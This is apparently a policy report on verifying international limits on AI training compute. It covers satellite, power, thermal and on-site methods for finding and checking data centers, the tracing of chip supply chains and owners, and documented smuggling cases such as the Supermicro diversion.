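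The most important step is to estimate power from cooling. Since the chips' electricity ends up as heat, equipment that can remove 100 megawatts of heat can support almost 100 megawatts of computing. Epoch fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. The model uses a unit's type, its floor area, and the number and diameter of its fans to predict how much heat it can remove. Epoch multiplies that by the number of units and divides by a factor that allows for heat from power supplies and lighting. The result is the IT power, which is the power available to the computing equipment alone. To get the site's peak power, Epoch multiplies the IT power by 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon, whose buildings are efficient, and by 1.4 for most others.

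An image of a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, for example, shows seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model gives a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the capacity stated in a permit.

The last step is to estimate the number of chips from the site's power. If nobody has disclosed which chips a site uses, the researchers assume it holds whatever its owner was buying about three months before the building opened. They divide the IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server and network around it. Epoch usually allows about 1,740 watts for a chip rated at 1,000 watts, so 100 megawatts of IT power would mean about 57,000 chips. The researchers then convert the total to H100-equivalents.

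### How accurate and complete the estimates are

Epoch AI says that actual cooling capacity could be as much as twice or as little as half what its model predicts, because operators can run the same equipment at different settings. The errors seem to be smaller in practice. The model's estimates were nearly perfect in the two cases where Epoch obtained the true cooling capacity, and where it had some other figure for comparison, they were between 77% and 118% of that figure. These checks probably make the model look a little more accurate than it is, because Epoch tuned it on the same data. Epoch also estimates that 80% of its figures for IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth.

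Mistaking one kind of equipment for another can cause much larger errors. Epoch at first mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft data center in Wisconsin for cooling towers, and the model gave 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Epoch therefore compares several kinds of evidence where it can. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, it considered six estimates of each building's power, from 139 to 190 megawatts, and settled on 147.

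Epoch's coverage has grown quickly since it started the project:

| Date | Sites | Estimated share of the world's AI compute |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 13 | about 15% |
| July 2026 | more than 60 | about 27% |
| September 2026 | 86 | 44% |
| Early December 2026 | 99 | 46% |

The first row comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), and all 13 sites in it were in the United States. The second comes from Liang's *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (2026), and the third from Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The increase between July and September must come largely from a wider search, since companies cannot have built that much in two months.

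The 99 sites have 15.7 gigawatts of IT power and draw up to 20.4 gigawatts in total, compared with New York City's peak demand of 11 gigawatts. Epoch AI estimates that the largest, Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, has 1,246 megawatts of IT power and nearly 1.5 million H100-equivalents. It is owned by SpaceXAI, formerly xAI.

Some of the 54% of compute missing from the list isn't hidden. Epoch mostly leaves out data centers that opened before 2024, and it has concentrated on large sites, although many sites below 100 megawatts could together hold a lot of chips. A government with its own satellites and informants could presumably find more. Epoch puts its current coverage between 30% and 79%, so the public has only a rough idea of how much AI compute it can locate.

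Coverage is thinnest in China. Globaia's *The Build-out*, a visualization of Epoch's data, notes that only three of the 86 sites in the September list were Chinese, and attributes this to what researchers can verify from open sources. China certainly has more large data centers than that. SemiAnalysis, a commercial research firm, has mapped more than 1,000 there, with over 24 gigawatts of capacity, though not all of them run AI. Its report, *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026), says published estimates of China's total capacity differ by a factor of 15. Several of the largest data center landlords have never listed their shares, and ByteDance, the biggest tenant, does not file the annual reports that American investors rely on.

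Outsiders can still measure a particular Chinese site, such as Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia. Its three zones contain nearly identical three-story buildings. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, left out the northern zone because its roofs had far fewer cooling towers. AI servers tend to use more than ten times the industry-average power for the same space, so buildings with so little cooling were unlikely to hold many of them. The other two zones had four finished buildings with enough cooling for 286 megawatts of computing.

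Ordinary photographs also showed whether the buildings were running. One image had water vapor above a cooling tower, and another had colored "ghosts" around the fans. The ghosts appear because satellites commonly record different colors a fraction of a second apart, so a moving blade is in a slightly different place in each color. These signs indicated that three of the four buildings were in use by August 2026.

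Cottier and Bye estimated that these three held the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, with a range of 36,000 to 141,000. At full speed, that much hardware would complete a run of 10^27 FLOP, the highest limit in any of the proposed bans, in under five months. Researchers using open sources could therefore find a site in China big enough to break even that limit. But they also relied on information from China that a government hiding a site would not publish. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, a dated log of the site, draws on an official ground-breaking ceremony, a local government notice that one building was complete, and a report that about 76% of the area's racks were occupied. Without the last figure, the estimate would have been about a third higher.

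### Ajman and Memphis

Satellite images also help check what companies say about their own sites. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* examines two cases, one in the United Arab Emirates and one in Tennessee.

Khazna, a large Middle Eastern builder of data centers, announced in October 2024 that it had begun a 100-megawatt AI data center in the emirate of Ajman. An image from the day before shows disturbed ground and the outline of the site. On April 21, 2025, Khazna announced that the steel structures were complete, but an image from April 3 shows unfinished foundations, and the metal frame was only nearing completion in August. According to the Federation's report, Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". Khazna first said that the site would be operational by the third quarter of 2025, but later said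 that the first phase would be complete in December 2026.

In 2024 xAI got permits for 15 temporary gas turbines at Colossus, its first large data center in Memphis, but aerial photographs taken for the Southern Environmental Law Center in spring 2025 showed 35. After public complaints xAI began removing the extra turbines, and by July 2025 it had approval for 15 permanent ones. A satellite image from October showed 12.

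In its report, the Federation also used images to estimate the power supply at Colossus. The local utility had published the capacity of one new substation, about 150 megawatts. A second substation in the images was roughly the same size, so the Federation inferred that it had the same capacity. This matched the utility's plans.

Epoch's images also showed that Elon Musk had exaggerated the capacity of Colossus 2. He claimed a gigawatt, but the site had only 350 megawatts of cooling in January 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*.

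In all these cases the researchers already knew where to look, and the companies wanted people to know about their data centers. Khazna and Musk overstated their progress, whereas a company or government breaking an AI ban would hide it. The Memphis photographs also depended on a plane being free to fly over the site. Another country can close its airspace, so foreign inspectors would usually have only satellites.

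Satellite images are better for ruling out a large secret building project than secret activity in an existing building. Clearing land, pouring foundations and raising a steel frame usually take many months, and a satellite passes over repeatedly in that time. Everlyn and colleagues write that Chinese builders routinely finish 100-megawatt data centers in under a year. That shortens the warning but still leaves time for many images. Once a site is complete, very little changes on the outside. According to the Federation's report, analysts probably can't reliably find even very large data centers from images alone if they have no idea where to look.

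### How small a site can be and still stand out

Koopmanschap and Barten looked at what happens to the visible signs as a site gets smaller. They compare each size with ordinary American buildings:

| H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling equipment | How common it is on American commercial buildings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Rows of cooling towers or a large water-cooled chiller plant | Cooling towers serve 43% of buildings above 18,500 square meters and 3% of the rest |
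| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers on the roof or on a concrete pad | Central chillers serve 3% of buildings, with 19% of all floor space |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Outdoor units like those of an ordinary air conditioner | Similar units serve 43% of buildings, with 58% of all floor space |

How much cooling a building has is better evidence of an AI data center than whether it has a cooling tower. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that a cooling tower would be an anomaly on a building just big enough for 10,000 H100s, but their percentages don't quite support this. The United States has nearly six million commercial buildings, and the 3% of smaller ones that have cooling towers still amount to well over 100,000. An office just big enough for 10,000 H100s, about 2,000 square meters, needs something like 0.2 megawatts of cooling, and a hall filled with the chips would need about 50 times as much.

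The equipment at a data center with 1,000 H100-equivalents looks like that of a hospital, hotel or supermarket. If the chips were in one corner of a mid-sized office building, the cooling on the roof would not look out of place. A container with 100 H100-equivalents needs no unusual equipment outside. A site that small would need more than 300 years to reach 10^27 FLOP, so a limit at that level would be fairly safe from it, but the 10^24 FLOP limit that Scher and colleagues propose would not be.

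*Data Center Classifier* (2025), a software project by the AI researcher Joshua Clymer, is the best test so far of whether a computer can find data centers in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognized every data center above 10 megawatts in its test and missed all four below that size, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. One of the smallest appears to have been a university's computing cluster.

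This is a very small sample. A classifier that could find half of all small sites would still miss four in a row about one time in 16. None of the four was between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the result doesn't show where in that range detection begins to fail. A perfect score on the larger sites also means little unless there were many of them. If there were ten, the classifier could easily have a miss rate of 10% or even 20% for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten concede that their 10-megawatt figure rests on this one analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

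False alarms matter as much as missed data centers in a search of a whole country. If a classifier wrongly flagged one American commercial building in a thousand, inspectors would have nearly 6,000 buildings to check. They could check them all within a few months in the United States, but not in a country that kept them out.

Even outsiders who can tell that a building is a data center would have many candidates to check for AI training, because ordinary data centers are common. Pilz and Heim (2023), in *Compute at Scale*, estimated that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts, and between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. They were only 70% confident in the first range and thought it was probably too low, because they lacked data on China and on companies' private data centers.

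The number has certainly grown since then. SemiAnalysis tracks more than 5,000 facilities outside China and 1,000 or more inside it, and Everlyn and colleagues put their combined capacity at about 111 gigawatts by the end of 2026, an average of about 18 megawatts each. A few giant sites pull up the average, but the number above 10 megawatts is now probably well beyond the top of Pilz and Heim's range. An undeclared 10-megawatt site would therefore be one of perhaps several thousand data centers of its size or larger.

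Inspectors would need some way to tell which of these hold AI chips. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, thought that satellites were unlikely to distinguish AI data centers from others. Horinger's analysis suggests that this was a little too pessimistic, since very dense cooling is a good sign of modern AI servers. But this sign is sometimes missing, as at Amazon's standard data centers, which have no obvious fans outside. Epoch AI says that one of these can still hold tens of thousands of Amazon's own AI chips, though it expects the design to become less practical as chips use more power.

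### Power records, exhaust and heat

Power companies can look for data centers in their records because a data center's electricity use stays high around the clock, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. A search for large, steady loads would easily find a 10-megawatt data center. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it would also find aluminum smelters, paper mills, chemical plants, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines, and perhaps some large hospitals and universities. At 1 megawatt, the list would include supermarkets and cold-storage warehouses. At 0.1 megawatts, a data center's load looks like that of any mid-sized business that runs all night.

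Power records and images are most useful together, because different buildings look suspicious in each. A paper mill uses power at a steady rate but doesn't look like a data center, and a large office tower may have many cooling units but uses far less power at night. A data center in an old factory might go unnoticed in a photograph but still stand out in power records.

Outsiders rarely see utilities' records. Even in the United States, no public list includes developers' requests to connect new data centers to the grid. Cleanview's *How we identified 500+ planned data centers* reports that developers often work through companies with uninformative names for as long as possible. Meta used one called Wildcat LLC. An agreement could require each government to hand over its utilities' records, but a government that wanted to cheat could edit them.

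An operator can also avoid the grid by generating its own power. But large generators are visible in other ways, as the Memphis turbines were, and their exhaust can now be measured from space. Colossus 2 gets electricity from a gas plant about 1.5 kilometers away in Southaven, Mississippi. *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (2026) measured the nitrogen oxides from the site's power generation using TEMPO, a NASA instrument that scans the contiguous United States every hour. Each TEMPO pixel covers about nine square kilometers.

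Measuring nitrogen oxides could show that a known power plant is running and roughly how hard, but it would be much less useful for finding a hidden site. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs about a hundredth of the nearly one gigawatt that Colossus 2 needed in July 2026, and its small plume can easily disappear among the exhaust of nearby roads and factories. The measurements also don't reveal what the electricity is for. And if companies routinely build their own power plants, as American policy may encourage, a private plant will no longer be suspicious in itself.

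Scher and Thiergart suggest that infrared satellite images could show which data centers are in use. The chips run and need cooling all day, so the building's temperature should change little. SatVu, the British company that photographed the mine in Rockdale, launched a new satellite, HotSat-2, in March 2026. In *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion*, SatVu advertises that customers can detect when a data center goes live. That seems plausible for a large site, because a working chiller yard should be easy to tell from an idle one. SatVu's claim that its imaging works in any weather is harder to believe, because thick cloud blocks the infrared light that these cameras detect.

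Heat is a weak basis for finding hidden data centers. Bakeries, foundries and laundries are also hot, and a data center with 100 H100s gives off about as much heat as a few dozen idling cars. Thermal images are most useful for checking whether anything is running in a building that inspectors already suspect.

Compressors and fans make the ground vibrate, and seismic sensors placed nearby can detect this even if a data center is underground. Because the sensors have to be near the right spot, Koopmanschap and Barten describe them as a way to confirm a suspicion. They add that a builder could dampen the vibrations.

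### Knowing what the chips are doing

Epoch often doesn't know who is using the chips, even at sites it has measured carefully. AI companies rent much of their computing power from cloud providers and tend to keep the arrangements secret. Knowing the customer wouldn't reveal whether the chips were training a model, because the same servers can train a new model one week and answer users' questions the next.

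Outsiders can learn little from a data center's internet traffic, because the chips in a training run exchange their results over cables inside the building. Koopmanschap and Barten describe the outside traffic as modest and intermittent, and an operator could cut it off during a run. An agreement that banned some AI work and allowed the rest would therefore need inspectors or instruments inside the data centers.

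*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) sets out six largely independent ways to check what a declared site is doing. One uses security features built into the chips, and two use separate monitoring devices attached to them. The other three rely on people, for instance through protected channels for whistleblowers. The aim is to make a cheat defeat all six. The devices would have to protect the owner's secrets, since no company or government will let a rival copy its models. Baker and colleagues thought that this could eventually work, but that many of the technologies still had to be built or tested against determined cheats.

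Researchers made progress on several of these in 2026:

- **Power meters.** In most large training runs, thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange results together, so their power use rises and falls in step. The load from answering many users' questions is less regular. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) shows that a meter outside the chips can detect training hidden in work that an operator has declared as inference. Over a long run, its statistical test catches most cases within a day, and inspectors can check the result as often as they like without raising the rate of false alarms.
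- **Current sensors.** *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) takes finer measurements from the supply current of an Nvidia H200 chip. The recordings include training, inference and work unrelated to AI, as well as training episodes concealed within declared inference.
- **Traffic records.** *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device on the link between a data center and the outside world. It would store a time-stamped fingerprint of all the traffic, a short code that doesn't reveal the contents. Inspectors could later ask the operator to show that the declared work accounts for that traffic.

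None of these methods is ready for enforcing a treaty. An operator could disguise the rhythm of training by making the chips do useless calculations between steps, which engineers already do at some sites to protect the power grid. Training spread across loosely connected groups of chips may not have a shared rhythm. The traffic records can confirm only that the operator's account is complete, so inspectors would still have to decide whether the work in it was allowed.

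Inspectors could also check an operator's account by repeating some of the work. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, Yonadav Shavit (2023) proposed that developers save copies of a model at intervals during training. An inspector could then run the declared data and code again from one copy and check whether this produces the next copy. This is strong evidence about declared runs, but to rule out undeclared ones, inspectors also need to account for the rest of the chips' time.

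*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates human inspection of data centers as deployable with current technology, though it takes a lot of labor and cannot be continuous. The paper also cites an assessment by Brundage and colleagues that the most demanding kind of audit is not yet feasible. That audit would combine short-notice visits, destructive tests of sample chips and continuous monitoring for deception.

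If inspectors cannot tell what a site is doing, they can insist that the operator turn it off. Koopmanschap and Barten treat complete shutdown as the last resort that makes the rest of the system reliable, since inspectors can cut the power to a whole building from one point. Outsiders could also check a shutdown to some extent, because a large data center with still fans, cold chillers and no load on the meter is clearly not training anything. A ban on all large-scale computing at a site is much easier to verify than a ban on one kind of computing, but governments would accept it only if they were very worried, because it would also stop ordinary services that people use.

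Naval officers had the same trouble with slave ships that they found empty, until treaties widened the evidence they could use. The first treaties required officers to find captives aboard, and power meters are similarly meant to catch an operator during training. Later treaties accepted proof that captives had been aboard earlier in the voyage. Saved copies of a model and traffic records resemble that proof, since they can point to past training. The equipment clause, which let officers seize ships fitted out for slaving, has no counterpart yet because an AI data center contains nothing like a slave deck. Its chips are more like the water casks that a merchant could carry with a customs certificate. A declaration of lawful computing is a similar certificate, but it is much harder to check because a data center can change its work within minutes, while a ship's casks stayed the same for the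 whole voyage.

An agreement could try to include its own equipment clause. Five of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared would restrict the speed of the connections between chips. A large training run needs fast links among thousands of chips, while answering a user's question usually needs them among a few dozen at most. If the agreement banned fast links between larger groups, an inspector could find a violation by looking at the cables and switches, without knowing what the chips had computed. Scientists who use large clusters for weather forecasts or physics would need exemptions, and developers would have a strong reason to find training methods that work over slow links.

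## Tracking AI chips from factory to data center

Small data centers look like ordinary buildings, so governments could track chips from the factory instead of searching for sites. Very few companies can make advanced AI chips, so it is fairly easy to estimate how many exist. Researchers have used public information to link more than three-quarters of the world's AI compute to named owners. But chips are easy to move once they leave the factory, and smugglers have sent hundreds of thousands to China despite American export controls that restrict sales of the best chips there.

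### From the lithography machine to the data center

An AI chip goes through these steps:

- Nvidia designs most AI chips. Google, Amazon and AMD design most of the rest.
- ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns onto silicon.
- TSMC, in Taiwan, uses these machines to make almost all advanced logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic.
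- SK Hynix and Samsung, in South Korea, and Micron, in the United States, make high-bandwidth memory (HBM). This consists of stacks of memory chips that supply data fast enough to keep the logic busy.
- TSMC mounts the logic and memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon, a process called advanced packaging.
- Companies such as Supermicro and Dell build the finished chips into servers and sell them to cloud companies, dealers and other buyers, who install them in data centers.

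Koopmanschap and Barten argue that governments could monitor production at these few companies and, in the worst case, halt it. The last step has many sellers and thousands of buyers, so it is not a bottleneck.

The best places to count AI chips are the packaging and memory stages of production. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), the four big American AI chip designers use 80% to 85% of TSMC's advanced packaging, and they took nearly all of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in the second half of 2025. They used only about 11% of the most advanced logic wafers, because the same factories make processors for phones and computers. An inspector in a logic factory would have to separate AI chips from those processors, which is less of a problem on an advanced packaging line, where most of the work is for AI.

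Inspectors could also check one company's records against another's. Nvidia's Blackwell chip, from the generation after the H100, has eight stacks of memory. If the memory makers shipped eight million stacks for Blackwells and TSMC reported only 900,000 finished chips, the companies would have to explain what happened to the other 800,000 stacks.

A correct chip count does not prove that the customer is who it claims to be. American rules have barred TSMC from making advanced chips for Huawei, the largest Chinese designer of AI chips, since 2020. Yet analysts who took apart Huawei's best chip of 2025 found logic dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung or SK Hynix. Another Chinese company had apparently ordered the dies under its own name.

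Buyers also stock up when they see a ban coming. Samsung shipped about seven million stacks of HBM to Chinese customers in December 2024, the month the United States restricted those sales. Any AI agreement that took months to negotiate would give its parties time to do the same.

### Chinese production

China is the only country seriously trying to build a separate supply chain. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. Huawei's chips are much weaker than Nvidia's, so its 2026 output will equal about 880,000 Nvidia H100s, compared with 23 million H100-equivalents from Nvidia. Huawei has still overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of AI compute, because legal imports from Nvidia largely stopped.

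Memory is Huawei's biggest problem. Epoch AI's rough breakdown of the 2026 chips is:

| Memory | Huawei chips |
|---|---|
| Slower memory that Chinese companies can already make in quantity | 750,000 |
| HBM stockpiled before the controls or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Chinese-made HBM | 240,000 |
| Other smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Huawei's stockpile of foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) should run out in 2026. If it then had only Chinese HBM, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. SMIC, the Chinese company that makes Huawei's logic dies, cannot buy extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines and fits about half as many transistors in the same area as TSMC. Epoch AI roughly estimates that even if Chinese memory production grew very quickly, Huawei's output in 2030 would be at most 18% of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

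China has therefore barely reduced the concentration so far. But even a small share of world production provides a lot of computing power. At full speed, 880,000 H100-equivalents would take about two weeks to perform 10^27 FLOP, the highest limit in any of the proposed bans.

Outside estimates of Chinese chip output are also too rough to enforce a treaty. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei makes just under 4% as much compute as Nvidia, but the top of its range is 6%, a difference of several hundred thousand H100-equivalents. An accurate count would require inspectors at SMIC and at China's memory makers. There are few of these companies, but the Chinese government would control access to them, and its compliance is what the inspectors would be checking.

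### Counting chips by owner

Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's data to show how much of the world's stock outsiders can assign to an owner:

| Owner | Millions |
|---|---|
| Identified companies | 15.7 |
| China | 1.1 |
| Other owners, some of them unknown | 3.4 |
| Total | 20.2 |

They describe these as chips, but the total matches Epoch AI's estimate in H100-equivalents, so the number of physical chips is different. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

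Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* estimates who owns AI chips without following individual chips. It estimates total sales mainly from the revenue that Nvidia and other sellers report, then divides the total among buyers using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and news reports of large purchases.

When this method cannot identify an owner, it is usually because the owner publishes little. The "other" category includes smaller companies that have no reason to announce how many chips they bought, but Nvidia or a server maker will have a record of the sale. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that much of the untraced 4.5 million (which includes China's share) could be traced, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

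Some of the untraced chips may be the result of a counting error. In April 2026 Epoch AI found that it had failed to subtract Oracle's chips from the "other" category, which inflated that category and the world total by about a million H100-equivalents. If Koopmanschap and Barten used the uncorrected data, their figure of 3.4 million should be closer to 2.4 million.

A chip with a known owner can still be in an unknown place. Epoch AI tracks who owns the chips, not where they are or who uses them. Until the end of April 2026, its figures for China also left out smuggled chips. Nvidia had sold those chips to somebody, so they must have been counted in another category, probably "other" in most cases. Adding Epoch AI's estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents brings China's total to about 1.8 million, or 9% of the world's. A separate Epoch AI estimate from customs records is close, at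 about 10%, although the two cover slightly different periods.

This is good accounting for outsiders, but an AI ban would need much better accounting. A cluster of 10,000 H100s, the speed limit that Miotti and colleagues propose, is about one two-thousandth of the 20.2 million. The stock is also growing so quickly that Nvidia's expected output in 2026 is larger than everything in the table.

### Smuggling

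The United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. In April 2025 it began requiring licenses for the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules. Smuggling under these controls is the best evidence of how easily people can hide and move individual chips.

An H100 sold as a plug-in card weighs a little over a kilogram and costs $25,000 or more, so it is worth about as much by weight as wholesale cocaine in the United States. But it is a legal product that looks like many others, so most smugglers have been able to ship whole servers as ordinary freight with false papers instead of hiding chips in car seats.

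Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) combines two methods to estimate that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That is about 3% of the world's AI compute and roughly a third of China's.

The first method starts with chips that left legal channels. Epoch AI added up public smuggling allegations covering nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, about nine-tenths of them from two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed. It then adjusted for false claims and undiscovered cases. Epoch AI assumes that outsiders have detected about a quarter of all smuggling, with a range of 10% to 80%, partly because roughly a quarter of tax evasion is detected. The detection rate affects the result more than anything else, but nobody has measured it for chips.

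The second method, which follows the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, multiplies the number of sellers in China by how much each sells. CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, and the stock that sellers claimed to hold implied about 100,000 H100s. Its estimate for 2024 was about 140,000 chips, with a range from about 20,000 to 800,000. The newsletter ChinaTalk later estimated a cumulative 452,000 H100-equivalents. The estimates from CNAS, ChinaTalk and Epoch AI roughly agree, but ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed much of the CNAS method, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

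Prosecutors in the United States and Singapore have brought several cases. The chip counts here are Epoch AI's:

| Case | Date | Chips | Alleged method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aperia and Li Ming, Singapore | Charges in February 2025 | about 15,600 | Lying to suppliers about who would use the servers |
| ALX Solutions, California | Charges in August 2025 | about 1,600 | Shipping through Singapore and Malaysia |
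| Hao Global, Texas | Guilty plea, made public in December 2025 | 1,776 | False shipping papers |
| Janford Realtor, Florida | Charges in November 2025 | 400 | A property firm that sold no property, and shipments through Malaysia and Thailand |
| Supermicro staff and a contractor, New York | Charges in March 2026 | about 80,000 | A front company in Southeast Asia, and dummy servers |

BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* describes another American case from March 2026, involving $170 million.

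The Supermicro case is by far the largest. According to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), the defendants are the company's co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw, a manager in its Taiwan office, and a contractor, Ting-Wei Sun. Prosecutors did not charge Supermicro itself. They allege that a Southeast Asian company bought servers worth $2.5 billion, and that brokers sent most of them on to China. If each server held eight chips, $2.5 billion would buy about 10,000 of them, weighing roughly a thousand tons.

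Surveillance footage allegedly shows Ting-Wei Sun and a co-conspirator using a hair dryer to remove serial-number stickers, which they then put on dummy servers to fool inspectors (Patel, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*, 2026). Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to smuggle goods (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). Another defendant, Liaw, pleaded not guilty and is due to stand trial in March 2027. Taiwan has also indicted nine people, reportedly including a senior Nvidia manager, for allegedly forging documents to cover up illegal server exports (Slashdot, *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China*, 2026).

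Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, is a more doubtful case. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found about 86,000 when it counted the equipment at Megaspeed's sites. The missing chips, roughly 50,000, may have gone to China or been in storage or in transit. Epoch AI's model allows for none of them having reached China.

Investigators have found diverted chips in several other ways:

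- **Storage space.** Prosecutors say that the front company in the Supermicro case could not have stored or used so many servers. Judges in the slave trade cases reasoned similarly when they ignored a ship's papers and looked at how its owner really did business.
- **Trade records.** China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers this consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.
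- **Purchasing records.** C4ADS, a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips in about six months. C4ADS (2026) also identified 50 shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia, worth about $13.4 million.
- **Advertising.** Dealers need customers, so reporters could simply call them.

The last three worked largely because selling smuggled chips is legal in China, so people there had little reason to hide them. Most of these methods find chips only after they have left the country. Late detection is still useful because one arrest can expose years of earlier shipments, whereas a border guard who finds one parcel of fentanyl learns little about the rest.

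Smuggled chips sell for perhaps one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, according to Epoch AI. By comparison, the price of Afghan opium rose about eightfold after the Taliban's ban. The small markup suggests that smuggling chips has not been very difficult or risky, although Chinese companies' ability to rent chips abroad probably also keeps prices down.

Companies with a stake in export policy publish many of the claims about smuggling. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, competes with Chinese developers and wants tighter controls. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that Chinese companies have stayed close to American ones only through talent, loopholes in the controls and copying from American models. Some of its evidence consists of press reports and untested criminal charges. Nvidia, by contrast, wants to sell more chips to China. It says it follows the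 rules and cannot see what happens to its products after they leave authorized channels. That is hard to reconcile with the stocktaking at Megaspeed, which shows that Nvidia can check on its customers when it wants to.

A ban on AI training could leak either more or less than the export controls have. If China joined a ban and meant to enforce it, its police could arrest dealers who now advertise openly, and customs officers could stop the servers they now let through. But a government that joined and cheated could move chips using its own aircraft, diplomats and military bases, and no smuggler in these cases had comparable resources.

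The American government has also relaxed its export rules. In December 2025 it announced that it would let Nvidia sell the H200 to China, and a January 2026 rule allowed licenses case by case. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that the rule could permit exports of up to a million chips. An H200 does arithmetic at about the same speed as an H100, so exports on that scale could nearly double the compute that the owner count attributes to China.

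### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company can rent restricted chips in another country and train a model on them without importing any. In March 2025 Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives of training data and used Nvidia chips in data centers there, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed by Fortune (2025). They planned to take the finished models home. Anthropic cites a *Financial Times* report that Alibaba and ByteDance now train their main models in Southeast Asia.

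Renting chips remotely is generally legal, because American export law covers the sale of chips but not remote access to them. The House of Representatives passed a bill to change this in January 2026, by 369 votes to 22, but by May the Senate had not passed it. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025 are available for rent. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate excludes rented chips.

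Rented chips are easy to find, but outsiders don't know who the customer is. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* therefore argues for a "Know Your Customer" scheme, like the identity checks banks must carry out. Renting is a serious gap in export controls, but it would matter less under an international ban if the country with the data center had joined. Inspectors could then examine the chips, whoever was using them. A country that stayed out could sell computing to anyone, which is one reason some proposals would also restrict cloud services for countries outside the agreement.

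### Chips, crops and ships

Chips, drug crops and slave ships differ most in how many people can make them:

| | AI chips | Drug crops | Slave ships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Producers | One to three companies at most of the critical steps | Hundreds of thousands of farmers | Shipyards in many countries |
| Counting production | Factory records, checked against memory shipments | Satellite surveys of fields | Nobody could do it, since the ships were ordinary merchant vessels |
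| Replacing losses | Another chip from the same few factories | Replanting | Another ship, sometimes a condemned one bought at auction |
| Hiding one unit | Easy | Hard for a field, easy for a kilo of heroin | Hard |

Chip inspectors could shut off new supply at a few factories but would struggle to find chips that had already left. Drug police have roughly the opposite problem, since they can find the fields but cannot stop farmers from planting more. Because governments can stop chips from being replaced, chips that leak out before a ban matter much more than chips lost afterwards, though even the earlier ones become less useful as they age and fail.

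Bans on cryptocurrency mining failed even though only a few companies make the machines, so concentrated production has not been enough by itself to enforce a ban. Dies made by TSMC also ended up in Huawei's chips. A manufacturer can count its products perfectly and still sell them to the wrong customer if nobody requires it to check who is buying.

### The case that compute is governable

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) gave the first full statement of the argument in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They begin by noting that AI developers need data, algorithms and compute, along with skilled people. Once someone publishes an algorithm, anyone can copy it at almost no cost. In the 1970s the American government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. A chip, in contrast, has to be manufactured and can serve only one user at a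 time.

They argue that compute has four useful properties:

1. It is detectable, because large-scale training takes thousands of chips in a big building with a heavy power supply.
2. It is excludable. Whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it by disconnecting it.
3. It is quantifiable, since inspectors can count chips and look up their speed.
4. A few companies dominate its supply chain, and newcomers would need many years and billions of dollars to compete.

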